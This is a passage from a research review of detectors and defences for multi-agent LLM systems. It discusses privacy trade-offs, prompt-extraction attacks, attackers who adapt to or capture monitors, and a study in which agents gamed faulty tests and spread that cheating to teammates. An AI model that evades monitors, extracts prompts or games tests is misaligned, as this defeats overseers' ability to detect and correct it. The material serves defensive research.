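Ownership limits Kairos differently than it limits a supervisor that reads prompts. To use Kairos, the defender must control the machine the agent runs on but doesn't need the agent's source code. The furniture shop could therefore put Kairos around its own agent but not around the freight company's.

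Kairos may also reveal some of the workings of a supposedly opaque agent, because it decrypts and logs the agent's traffic to its model provider before forwarding it. That traffic would normally contain the system prompt if the agent assembles the prompt locally. It would reveal much less if the agent contacts only its vendor's server and the vendor adds the prompt there.

The monitor can miss some attacks by a deliberately malicious agent. It tracks values mainly by matching text, so an agent may get a stolen password past the policy by disguising it. All file changes and requests still have to pass through the monitor, but it may approve a harmful one. Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm caused only by the text of an agent's answer, such as a false freight quote.

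Each company could therefore use Kairos to limit what its own agent does, and use the signed record to investigate what other companies' agents reported.

### Little evidence from open systems

Both designs would matter most where agents can join and leave, but researchers rarely test those conditions. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, membership was fixed in advance. In the other two, agents could create a limited number of new agents under one administrator.

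Most tests also begin after someone has decided which agents to admit and trust, so they provide little evidence about how a system should vet newcomers, change its trust in them or remove their access. The experiments by Laws and colleagues have the same limitation because they used teams of four known agents.

Results from a fixed group can mislead when membership changes. SentinelNet's tests had three attackers among eight agents, or 37.5%. If each attacker could bring in one malicious helper, there would be six attackers among eleven agents, or 55%. A defence that needed an honest majority would then fail even though nobody had corrupted an honest agent. Yang and colleagues found that only 18 of the 44 works gave an exact number of agents, so readers can't always tell what share of the agents was malicious.

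An excluded agent might also return under another name, without its bad reputation, unless whoever admits new agents checks who owns them. A signed record can link bad behaviour to a particular key, but it doesn't show that a new key belongs to the same owner.

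## What each defence does to privacy

Any detector needs information that somebody may want to keep private. When the furniture shop's agent books a delivery with the freight company's agent, their messages may include a customer's name and address. The freight agent's system prompt may contain the company's discount rules, and its tools may show which carriers the company uses. How the company's agents are linked can also be a secret, because a competitor could copy the design.

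A defence can protect the company's privacy while exposing the customer's, or the reverse. PsySafe's Doctor reads prompts, so it sees the freight company's secrets but doesn't need the customer's messages. AgentXposed can't read the prompt, but it reads the whole conversation, including the customer's messages. Hiding prompts from a detector therefore protects the company more than the customer.

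### What each defence collects

The table gives the shortest time for which each method needs its data. An operator may keep the data much longer.

| Defence | What it collects | Who holds it | How long it needs it | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsySafe's Doctor | System prompts and questionnaire answers | The supervisor's operator | Until the agent passes the test | Owners' instructions, and any user data in them |
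| AgentXposed | The conversation, tool use and answers to questions | One central operator | From the baseline to the verdict | Users' data, including anything the questions drew out |
| SentinelNet | The full debate transcript | The owner of every protected agent | Until the debate ends | The whole transcript, from any one owner |
| Graph detectors | Numerical versions of the messages, and the links between agents | One central operator | The current and recent rounds | Much of the text, and the system's structure |
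| AcMAS | Activations, and their average over honest runs | Whoever runs the model | One response for the activations; as long as the detector runs for the average | Possibly some of the text behind the activations |
| PropGuard | Messages, memories and tool results | One central operator | Until the task no longer needs repair | Nearly everything the agents knew |
| Signed trace | Every delegation and result | Later agents, the user and the auditor | Until the audit ends | Users' data, prices, and who worked for whom |

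Spreading detection among peers can create more copies of the data. If eight companies each hold the transcript, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 15%. Sharing the transcript adds little risk in a debate where every agent already receives every message, but much more in a supply chain where each company would otherwise see only its own part.

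Graph detectors store messages as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered nearly the original wording from embeddings, and concludes that sharing them amounts to sharing the conversation.

### How much private data agents pass around

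In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much sensitive information agents share with one another. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three. For instance, a clinic's scheduling agent needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field the task didn't require appeared in a channel, either word for word or paraphrased.

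The scenarios ran on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Where a leak occurred | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. An audit of final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

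Most of the leakage was ordinary oversharing. Messages leaked private information in 69.3% of runs with no attacker and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack. The rate varied more between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

El Yagoubi and colleagues use "output-only" for audits that check just the final answer. AgentXposed and SentinelNet are output-only in a broader sense, because they also read the messages between agents. They could detect oversharing that a final-answer audit misses, but they would give the detector's operator another copy of the data.

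This study counts unnecessary sharing between two trusted agents as a leak, even if no outsider ever sees the data. The researchers distinguish such leaks from breaches, but point out that oversharing makes a breach more likely.

### Asking agents for more

A detector that questions agents can obtain information that never appeared in the conversation. Bot-Mod, for example, asks for details that a moderator could check. An honest freight agent asked for such details might describe another customer's shipment to prove itself.

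Laws and colleagues tested how readily agents reveal such information to a malicious teammate. They attacked AgentNet, a system in which agents store records of past tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new task. The table shows how closely the information the attacker obtained matched the original.

| Information sought | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant past tasks, from one agent | 94% | 55% |
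| Relevant past tasks, from every other agent | 93% | 55% |
| Name and family of the model | 66% | 52% |
| System prompts | 1% | 33% |

These figures cover only runs in which the task reached the attacker, and the first two rows cover only records an agent had retrieved for the current task. Agents running gpt-6.1-sol still solved 83% to 90% of the tasks, compared with 91% without an attacker, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

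The stronger model revealed almost none of its instructions but nearly all the relevant past work. Laws and colleagues think that its developer trained it to refuse requests for system prompts. Such training protects the agent's owner, but evidently didn't protect the people whose earlier tasks were in memory.

The requests came from an attacker, so the results don't show how much private information AgentXposed or Bot-Mod would draw out. They do suggest that agents are poor at recognising when a question goes beyond the task. If an agent does recognise this and refuses to answer, a detector might mistake the refusal for evasion.

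Some of the risk came from access the agents didn't need. AgentNet's published code let agents read their neighbours' memories when deciding where to send work. Laws and colleagues turned this off before their tests and found no measurable effect on accuracy.

The auditor identified the attacker in every confidentiality test, although its instructions stated that there was one. By then the attacker already had the information, and the signed record could spread it further. If the freight agent included details of another customer's shipment in its result, every later agent and the auditor would receive a copy, even if agents checked only the latest signature.

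However, the signed record adds less exposure than this may suggest, because AgentNet already passes all the finished work to each new agent. The record adds who did each step, when they did it and what instructions they passed on.

### Extracting prompts from outside

A prompt hidden from the detector can still leak to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested an attack called MASLeak on 810 synthetic applications for software, finance and medicine. The attacker knew only an application's general purpose. Like an ordinary customer, it could send requests to the first agent and read the last agent's answer. It typically needed fewer than ten requests.

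The reported success rate for system prompts and task instructions is 87%. That number matches the average similarity between the extracted and original text for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models tested, so it isn't the share of prompts stolen. The attack recovered the exact system prompt 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 52% to 60% with the other models. It identified between 35% and 71% of the agents' tools, depending on the model.

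The system's structure was easier to obtain. The estimated number of agents was nearly always right, and the reconstructed links scored 0.87 to 0.90 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

MASLeak also recovered the exact system prompt about 62% of the time in 20 more realistic applications. The researchers ran ten public designs on their own machines, and doctoral students built the other ten for the study. Existing defences were weak. Adding warnings and similar text to the prompts lowered exact recovery from 62% to between 46% and 48% in one set of tests, and two detection methods missed 82% and 72% of the attacks.

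Newer models may protect their prompts better. Laws and colleagues found a low figure for gpt-6.1-sol, but they used a different attack, so this evidence is only suggestive. Either way, a supervisor that stores every prompt in one place gives attackers another target.

### Removing names before the detector reads them

Redaction replaces sensitive values with placeholders. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a redactor that does this just before a service sends text to a model, so the model's provider, the logs and the trace store receive only the placeholders. The service can restore the real values later.

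Placeholders must be consistent across agents for a detector to compare their messages. In the accounts team, two payments of €6,000 to "Supplier 1" still add up to €12,000. If each agent numbered its suppliers separately, the same payments might appear to go to two companies, and the detector would miss the problem. Consistent placeholders require a shared list matching each one to a real name, and anyone who obtains the list can undo the redaction.

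Redaction can also leave enough context for an adversary to guess the removed value. In a test from *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), an adversary picked the correct value from four candidates 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Redacting the messages that agents themselves receive can interfere with their work. *SlotGuard* (2026) warns that an agent may mistake a placeholder for a missing value or copy it into a command that then fails. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In 50 other scenarios where agents could share no sensitive data, they completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks.

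An operator could avoid that drawback by redacting only the detector's copy. This would limit the information the detector receives, but the agents would still overshare with one another.

### Training a detector without pooling conversations

Yu and colleagues tested a way for several companies to train a detector together without sharing their conversations. Companies may need to cooperate because detectors can transfer poorly to new settings. G-Safeguard, trained on synthetic attacks, had an AUROC of 0.51 on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of more realistic tasks. Retraining on conversations from that benchmark raised it to 0.70. But one company may have seen few attacks, and other companies are unlikely to share their records.

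The system they built, FGLGuard, uses federated learning:

- A server sends every operator the same copy of a graph detector.
- Each operator uses a safety judge to label its own conversations as safe or unsafe, and trains its copy on them.
- The operators send back their copies' parameters but not their conversations.
- The server averages the parameters and sends out the new version. The process then repeats, for 40 rounds in total.

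In round *r*, operator *k* adjusts its parameters θ to make the following as small as possible:

$$\ell_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\left\lVert\theta - \theta^{(r)}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_k$ measures the detector's errors on the operator's own conversations, and $\theta^{(r)}$ is the version of the detector the server sent out. The second term, with μ set to 0.01, discourages large changes from that version. Without it, an operator that had seen no attacks might push the detector towards classifying everything as safe.

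The server then calculates a weighted average:

$$\theta^{(r+1)} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta_k$$

The weights α give each type of work equal influence, then divide that influence among the operators doing that work in proportion to how much data they hold. Suppose two banks have 3,000 and 1,000 agent records and a hospital has 1,000. The hospital gets a weight of 1/2, the larger bank 3/8 and the smaller bank 1/8. If the hospital's value for a parameter is 1.0, the larger bank's is 0.2 and the smaller bank's is 0.6, the new value is 0.65. Weighting by data size alone would give 0.44, which is closer to the larger bank's value.

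To set the threshold, the operators run the finished detector on conversations they held back and send the server only the scores and labels. The server chooses the threshold that catches the most unsafe conversations while flagging at most 10% of the safe ones.

The next table compares FGLGuard with a detector trained on the same conversations pooled in one place. The comparison used eight simulated operators, two for each benchmark.

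| Benchmark | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, federated |
|---|---|---|
| Tool injection | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| R-Judge | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| AgentDojo | 0.619 | 0.589 |

Keeping the data separate lowered AUROC by at most 0.03, although neither detector was much better than guessing on AgentDojo. When all the operators did the same kind of work, FGLGuard scored 0.73 on Agent-SafetyBench, compared with 0.70 for a version of G-Safeguard trained on pooled data. FGLGuard represents agents differently, so separating the data probably didn't cause this improvement.

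The drop in detection performance was much larger when the operators had very different experience of attacks. In one test where half of them had seen no unsafe conversations, FGLGuard's AUROC was 0.58, compared with about 0.70 for pooled training and 0.51 for operators that trained alone. Federated learning was still better than training alone, but it lost most of the benefit of pooling in a case where operators had a lot to learn from one another.

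Yu and colleagues tested the method with simulated operators rather than real companies. The server sees each operator's parameters, which can retain some information about the training data. The method mainly protects operators from one another. Each operator's judge and detector still read its conversations in full, so its customers gain no privacy from the operator itself.

### Proving that a detector ran

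The furniture shop may want assurance that the freight company checks its agent, while the freight company wants to keep the agent private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both needs with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or change.

The developer loads a public safety filter, and the hardware records a hash of the filter's code. The private agent then runs inside the same area, behind the filter. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing the filter's hash and a hash of the request and response. The shop can check the statement against the filter's published code without seeing the agent's prompt.

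Jin and colleagues altered the filter, the signed statement and the response, and the checks caught every change. Generating responses and running the filter took 25% to 38% longer. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

The signed statement proves that the filter ran, but not that it classified the content correctly. One filter in the tests caught only 54% of unsafe content. Like hidden prompts, the method mainly protects the agent's owner. It doesn't hide the shop's messages from the freight company, and the agent in the experiments sent its model requests to outside providers.

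A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It could in principle do the same job without special hardware, but Jin and colleagues think it requires too much computation to be practical.

### Data minimisation and logging in EU law

An operator in the European Union may have to limit what a detector collects while also keeping records of what the agents did. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It also limits how long an organisation may keep the data in a form that identifies people. Article 25 requires organisations to build these protections into their systems.

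El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that giving a scheduling agent a patient's full medical record could break these rules even if the record never leaves the organisation. They add that the legal status of messages between agents is still unsettled.

The GDPR doesn't rule out monitoring. Article 32 requires appropriate security for personal data, and a detector may be part of that. But the operator must be able to justify what the detector reads and how long it keeps the data, and a permanent archive is harder to justify than a brief check. The regulation covers only personal data, so the freight company would have to protect its discount rules through contracts or trade-secret law.

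By contrast, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be capable of recording events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

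The two laws can probably be reconciled in many cases, because Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and doesn't explicitly require a copy of every message. A recruitment team might log which agent sent what type of record to which other agent, the time and the detector's score, and delete the applicants' details sooner. But after the deletion, an auditor could no longer check whether an agent had misrepresented an applicant.

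## What happens when an attacker adapts to the detector or captures it?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can avoid it by changing its own behaviour, so that the detector runs correctly but still reaches the wrong verdict. For example, a malicious coder might learn to write like its teammates. The attacker can also compromise the detector and decide the verdict itself, such as by gaining control of the supervisor.

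Better evidence makes a detector harder to avoid, but it is no help once the attacker controls the detector.

Most tests of agent defences use attacks that don't change in response to the defence, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025). The survey adds that across machine learning, many defences that first looked effective failed soon after publication, mainly because nobody had tested them thoroughly against attackers who adapted.

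### What an attacker would have to fake

If an attacker were indistinguishable from an honest agent in all the data available to the detector, the total variation distance between the two would be zero, and no detector using that data could beat chance. The attacker would also have to do its harm in ways that data doesn't capture. In practice, the difficulty of imitation matters most, and it depends on the evidence a defence relies on.

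- **Questionnaire answers.** In PsySafe, Zhang and colleagues send an agent's prompt to the Doctor only if the agent's answers look dangerous. An agent that passes the questionnaire keeps its prompt to itself, so the Doctor's privileged access depends on a self-report. Faking the answers costs the attacker almost nothing, because they have no effect on the task. A supervisor that read every prompt would avoid this weakness.
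- **Consistent conduct.** AgentXposed looks for changes in an agent's behaviour and for suspicious answers under questioning. It already caught covert behaviour less often than overt malice. Xie and colleagues designed the covert behaviours to avoid the usual signs of an anomaly, which is an easier test than an attacker who knew the trait scores would set.
- **Correct content.** SentinelNet scores the quality of each reply. This is expensive to fake, since an attacker that always gives good answers has stopped attacking. It protects only against harm that shows up as bad answers, however.
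- **Normal activations.** An attacker who can only send text to an agent has no direct control over the agent's activations. An attacker who runs the agent's model does, and could also hand over false readings.

Detection could also become harder without any attacker adapting. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

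### Detectors tested against attackers who knew about them

The most informative test comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*. Their detector, BPD, is central and reads only messages. It estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's final answer, then looks for agents whose contributions differ from the others'.

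A separate language model labels each message by how the receiver responded to it: 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neither. BPD then works backwards from the end of the discussion. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's and −1 if it doesn't. In earlier rounds, the score of agent *i* is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\,S_j$$

where the sum covers the $k_i$ agents that received its message, $g_{ij}$ is the label and $S_j$ is the receiver's score in the next round. Suppose the planner writes to the coder and the checker, and both end up with the team's answer. If both agreed with the planner, it scores 1. If one agreed and the other contradicted it, it scores 0.

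BPD averages each agent's scores over the rounds and measures how far that average is from everyone else's:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\hat S_i - \hat S_j\right|$$

BPD flags an agent if its deviation is at least 1.5. If four honest agents average 0.8 and an attacker averages −0.9, the attacker's deviation is 1.7 and BPD cuts off its messages. An attacker averaging −0.6 would have a deviation of 1.4 and would pass.

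In the adaptive test, the attackers knew who talked to whom, how the scoring worked and what their neighbours' current scores were. The teams ran on GPT-4o and answered general-knowledge questions. Five agents commented on one another's answers in the flat structure, while two advisers commented on the answers of five other agents in the hierarchy.

Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard, the graph detector that learns from normal conversations, against an adaptive attack they describe as simple. The attack aimed to make malicious replies read more like honest ones.

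| Detector and team structure | Measure | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPD, flat | Attackers correctly identified | 91% | 81% |
| BPD, hierarchy | Attackers correctly identified | 93% | 82% |
| BlindGuard, chain | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BlindGuard, star | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| BlindGuard, tree | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BlindGuard, random links | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.78 |

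The drop of about 10 points doubled BPD's failure rate in flat teams, from 9% to 19%, and raised it from 7% to 18% in the hierarchy. The worst results were on chemistry questions, where identification fell from 91% to 69% in flat teams and from 93% to 67% in the hierarchy. Unattacked teams also made the most mistakes on chemistry. An attacker is harder to identify when honest agents often disagree or get things wrong.

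The teams' accuracy fell much less, from 86% to 83% in flat teams and from 87% to 85% in the hierarchy. Wu and colleagues say this is because BPD also cuts off honest agents that are easily misled. Another possible reason is that an attacker does less damage when it has to behave better to escape notice. They don't report how undefended teams did against the adapted attack, a result that would help separate the two explanations.

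BlindGuard's scores barely changed against the adapted attack and improved slightly in two team structures, but the attack was probably too weak to reveal much. Miao and colleagues also tried a conspiracy in which one attacker drew attention to itself while the others stayed inconspicuous. In chain, star and random teams, 17% to 19% of attacks succeeded after three rounds with BlindGuard, compared with about 20% with G-Safeguard and 31% to 36% with no defence. However, BlindGuard could flag three agents and there were only three attackers, so it could flag the decoy and still catch the other two.

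G-Safeguard was less accurate against attackers that copied other agents' replies and subtly changed their meaning. In tests by Wu and colleagues, its accuracy was 83% in flat teams and 81% in the hierarchy, compared with 95% and 94% for BPD. When the team's links and the attackers' identities also changed over time, G-Safeguard's accuracy stayed at 83% in flat teams but fell to 74% in the hierarchy.

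For single agents, *AgentShield* (2026) describes a defence that plants fake tools and treats any use of them as a sign of compromise. (The multi-agent auditing system of the same name is a different design.) The researchers wrote 48 attacks to evade the defence, assuming an attacker who knew nothing specific about it, knew the names of the fake tools, or knew the whole defence. They ran each attack three times on four models and in three languages.

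Seven of these attacks evaded detection on the open-source models, and none did on the commercial ones. The paper presents the commercial result as zero evasions in 1,728 attempts, but that total covers all four models, including the open-source ones. GPT-5-mini refused every attack. GPT-4o-mini fell for 43, and the defence caught them all, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The attackers were also outsiders trying to mislead an honest agent. A company that deliberately deploys a malicious agent has much more control than an outsider over which tools the agent uses.

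Kairos, the monitor that surrounds a single agent, also let more prompt injections through on the benchmark that rewrites failed attacks. In all of these tests except the BlindGuard one, attackers who adapted succeeded more often, but the defences remained useful.

### Defences that only argue they would hold up

Feng and Pan discuss adaptive attackers in the SentinelNet paper but report no experiment with them. They argue that imitating the style of a good reply won't work, because the scorer has learned to recognise correct content. They expect gradual manipulation to fail because SentinelNet removes the lowest-scoring agents every round and several independent detectors check each reply. They also say that collusion has limited effect because SentinelNet scores each agent separately.

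The first argument is fairly strong for questions with clear answers. It is weaker for a contract or a travel plan, where a small scoring model may be unable to tell good advice from well-written bad advice. The argument about gradual manipulation assumes that the detectors are independent, but SentinelNet's detectors are copies of one trained model. Scoring replies separately also doesn't rule out collusion, because the scorer reads each reply with a summary of the debate, which colluding agents can influence.

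AutoInject, one of the attacks in the SentinelNet tests, adapted its content to what the other agents wrote, not to the detector's scores.

Xu and colleagues are more cautious about AcMAS. They call attacks that gradually shift an agent's activations an open challenge and leave them to future work. They think such an attack would be difficult because the attacker would have to supply carefully prepared inputs for a long time without any of them triggering an alarm.

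The AcMAS paper suggests updating the prototype of normal activations only with responses that AcMAS has judged honest. But the published method already does this, weighting the old prototype at 70% and the agents that have just passed at 30%. The slow update limits the damage from any one mistake, but an attacker that passes every time still influences what counts as normal. An attacker can't shift the prototype this way in systems without rounds.

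The main experiments included attacks that copied the format and style of ordinary queries, which makes them hard for detectors that read text, such as G-Safeguard, to catch. The attacks weren't designed to fool a detector that reads activations, like AcMAS, so AcMAS faced an easier test than its competitors.

### What an attacker gains by capturing a detector

A captured supervisor is the most dangerous of the three because it can turn honest agents into malicious ones. Even ordinary agents tend to fail PsySafe's questionnaire, so the Doctor would give new prompts to most of an honest team. An attacker who controlled the Doctor could corrupt all of those agents without changing the questionnaire, and users would not see the new prompts because they are hidden.

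An attacker who captures an output-only detector can use it to clear malicious agents and cut off honest ones, which may be enough to decide the team's answer, but can't use it to change any agent's instructions. AgentXposed can also send messages that guide a suspect back to its role, and an attacker who captured it could use these messages to mislead agents.

A captured peer detector directly affects only the agents that rely on it. If an attacker controls one SentinelNet detector, the agent it protects may ignore honest agents and listen to attackers, but the other agents keep their own blacklists and can still ignore that agent. One capture can still matter in a close vote. The SentinelNet tests had five honest agents and three attackers, so one honest agent changing sides would tie the vote at four each.

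This containment fails if the attacker captures something the peers share. SentinelNet's detectors all use the same scorer, so an attacker who altered the scorer before the operator installed it would control every copy. Capturing the coordinator that runs DynaTrust's juries would be much like capturing a central detector.

Wu and colleagues are among the few to have measured partial capture. They let compromised parts of the system reverse the labels on messages, so that a contradiction counted as agreement. Answer accuracy fell from 86% to 84% in flat teams and from 87% to 85% in the hierarchy, still above the 76% and 79% of undefended teams. They don't report how often BPD still found the attackers, and they didn't test an attacker who controlled the whole detector.

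### One hardened component or many exposed ones

Defenders of central supervision can reply that one component is easier to protect than many. An operator can run the supervisor on a separate machine, restrict who may change it and check its software regularly. Eight companies that each run their own detector are unlikely to all take these precautions.

Suppose a hardened supervisor for eight agents has a 1% chance of being captured in a year, and each of eight peer detectors has a 5% chance. The expected number of agents exposed per year is 8 × 1% = 0.08 with the supervisor and 8 × 5% = 0.4 with the peer detectors, so the supervisor is five times safer by this measure.

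The result is different if the main concern is losing most of the team at once. The supervisor has a 1% chance of exposing all eight agents. If captures are independent, the chance of losing five or more peer detectors is about 1 in 65,000. But if all eight detectors run the same software and one flaw lets an attacker capture them all, the chance of losing the whole team is 5%, higher than with the supervisor.

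So the reply is sound for average losses, and it also holds for catastrophic ones when the peers are alike.

Isolation also has a limit, because a supervisor has to read text that attackers may have written, as the Doctor does when it reads the suspect's prompt and answers. Operators can make a captured supervisor less useful to an attacker by narrowing its powers. A supervisor that could only restore saved prompts would be far less useful than one that could write new ones, but it would lose the flexibility that makes the Doctor attractive.

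### When five detectors are better than one

Suppose five detectors each miss 12% of attackers, which is within SentinelNet's published range of 9% to 14%, and the team acts on a majority vote. An attacker escapes if at least three detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.12^{k}\,0.88^{5-k} \approx 1.4\%$$

If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the majority still misses 12%. Their mistakes will often overlap only partly. If half of each detector's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, the majority misses about 6.2%, because voting removes nearly all of the independent misses but none of the shared ones.

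SentinelNet is close to the second case because its detectors share a scorer, and they don't vote anyway. Copies of a detector also help an attacker who adapts, since whatever fools one will usually fool the rest.

The next table adds captured detectors, which always vote to clear the attacker.

| Detectors captured, out of five | Attackers missed, independent errors | Attackers missed, identical errors |
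|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

If an attacker captures one of five independent detectors, the group still does better than a single uncaptured detector. If the attacker captures two, the group does much worse, because all three remaining detectors must catch the attacker.

Detectors would need to run on different models, learn from different examples and draw on different evidence for their errors to be independent. Separate companies may be more likely than one operator to have this variety, but they might also all buy the same product. Yang and colleagues warn that agents with shared models, prompts or sources can agree even when they have little independent support for their view.

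### The one-third limit

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty participant may do anything, including telling different things to different peers. The classical result is that *n* participants can be sure of reaching agreement only if the number of faulty ones, *f*, satisfies

$$f < \frac{n}{3}$$

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty ones but not three, the example that Yang and colleagues use.

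In the smallest case, the furniture shop's agent has to agree with the wholesaler's and the freight company's agents on whether to accept an order. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tells the shop's agent "accept", but the freight agent reports that the wholesaler's agent told it "reject". One of the two is lying, and the shop's agent can't tell which. A fourth, honest agent that also heard from the wholesaler's agent would give the honest agents enough reports to settle on the same decision.

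Signed messages help, because the freight agent would have to produce a "reject" signed by the wholesaler. The one-third limit still applies with signatures if there is no reliable maximum on how long messages take to arrive.

The limit also assumes a known list of participants, each counted once, so a company could get around it by entering several agents under different names. Yang and colleagues therefore consider claims about what fraction of attackers a system can tolerate to be incomplete unless the system defines who may join and how it checks their identities.

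Even when its conditions hold, the result guarantees only agreement, and honest agents can agree on a false claim if they all believe it. A defence can still work when attackers exceed the limit. SentinelNet's test groups answered most questions correctly even though attackers made up more than a third of their members. But there is no general guarantee at that level, so success depends on how well the scorer handles the particular attack.

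BPD has a similar limit. Two attackers among five agents make up more than a third of the group, which exceeds the Byzantine threshold, and Wu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their study. By their formula, if both attackers score −1 and all three honest agents score 1, each attacker's deviation is (0 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5, which just reaches the threshold for being flagged. If the scores are any less extreme, BPD flags neither attacker.

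### Cheating that spreads between agents

These calculations treat the number of bad agents as fixed, but honest agents can pick up bad behaviour from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

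When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether they were accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated.

The agents couldn't have copied their teammates at that point. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. So a shared instruction can push many agents towards the same misconduct at once, much as a shared scorer gives many detectors the same blind spot.

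In other experiments in the study, cheating spread directly from one agent to another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so the agents' failures were not independent.

Vaid's experiments tested agents that were programming, not judging other agents, so they are indirect evidence about detectors. The risk is probably greatest for designs such as DynaTrust, whose jurors are working members of the team and see others misbehave without consequences. SentinelNet's scorer doesn't learn during a debate, so it is less likely to adopt bad behavior, but the agents it protects still could.

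## What each defence can do after an alarm, and what it costs

After an alarm, an operator's options depend on what they control. The furniture shop can make its own agent ignore the freight company's agent, but it can't rewrite the freight agent's prompt. The table lists six responses, roughly in order of the authority they need.

| Response | Example | Authority needed | How to reverse a mistake |
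|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the agent | SentinelNet's private blacklists | Control of one's own agent | Start listening again |
| Redirect it by message | AgentXposed's "Guide" | A way to write to the agent | Send a correction |
| Remove it | AgentXposed's "Kick" | Control over who takes part | Readmit the agent, which has missed some of the work |
| Rewrite its prompt | PsySafe's Doctor | Write access to the system prompt | Restore a saved copy |
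| Correct its activations | AcMAS | Control of the running model | Generate the response again without the correction |
| Undo its effects | PropGuard | Access to memories and tool results, and the power to rerun steps | Restore the earlier state, if a copy exists |

The responses that need little authority fix less of the problem. An agent blacklisted by one company can still mislead everyone else, and an agent reminded of its role still has its malicious prompt.

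### Removing an agent or talking it round

Xie and colleagues compared two of these responses, Guide and Kick. Guide sends the flagged agent several messages, written as if from the client, that remind it of its role and task. Kick removes the agent from the team.

They tested Kick and Guide against suboptimal fixation, in which an agent keeps arguing for an inferior answer. Kick raised accuracy by around 10 points in several settings with knowledge or arithmetic questions, and Guide usually raised it by less. But on the programming test HumanEval, Kick lowered accuracy in all three team structures, while Guide raised it by 2 to 4 points in each. With 100 questions per setting, Guide's gain amounts to only two to four more correct programs, though it was consistent across the three structures.

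Xie and colleagues suggest that Kick did badly on programming because it left the team with one agent fewer. Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. When they enlarged a decentralised team from three agents to six, one of them malicious, HumanEval accuracy fell from 56% to 31%. The attacker was still present, so the results don't strictly conflict, but extra agents don't always help. In centralised teams, losing a particular role may matter more than having one agent fewer.

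*INFA-Guard* reports a separate test of both responses against different attacks. The table shows how often the majority of a team of GPT-4o-mini agents reached the right answer after three rounds.

| Questions | No defence | Guide | Kick | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 42% | 47% | 52% | 77% |
| General knowledge | 60% | 57% | 60% | 85% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 75% | 65% | 93% |

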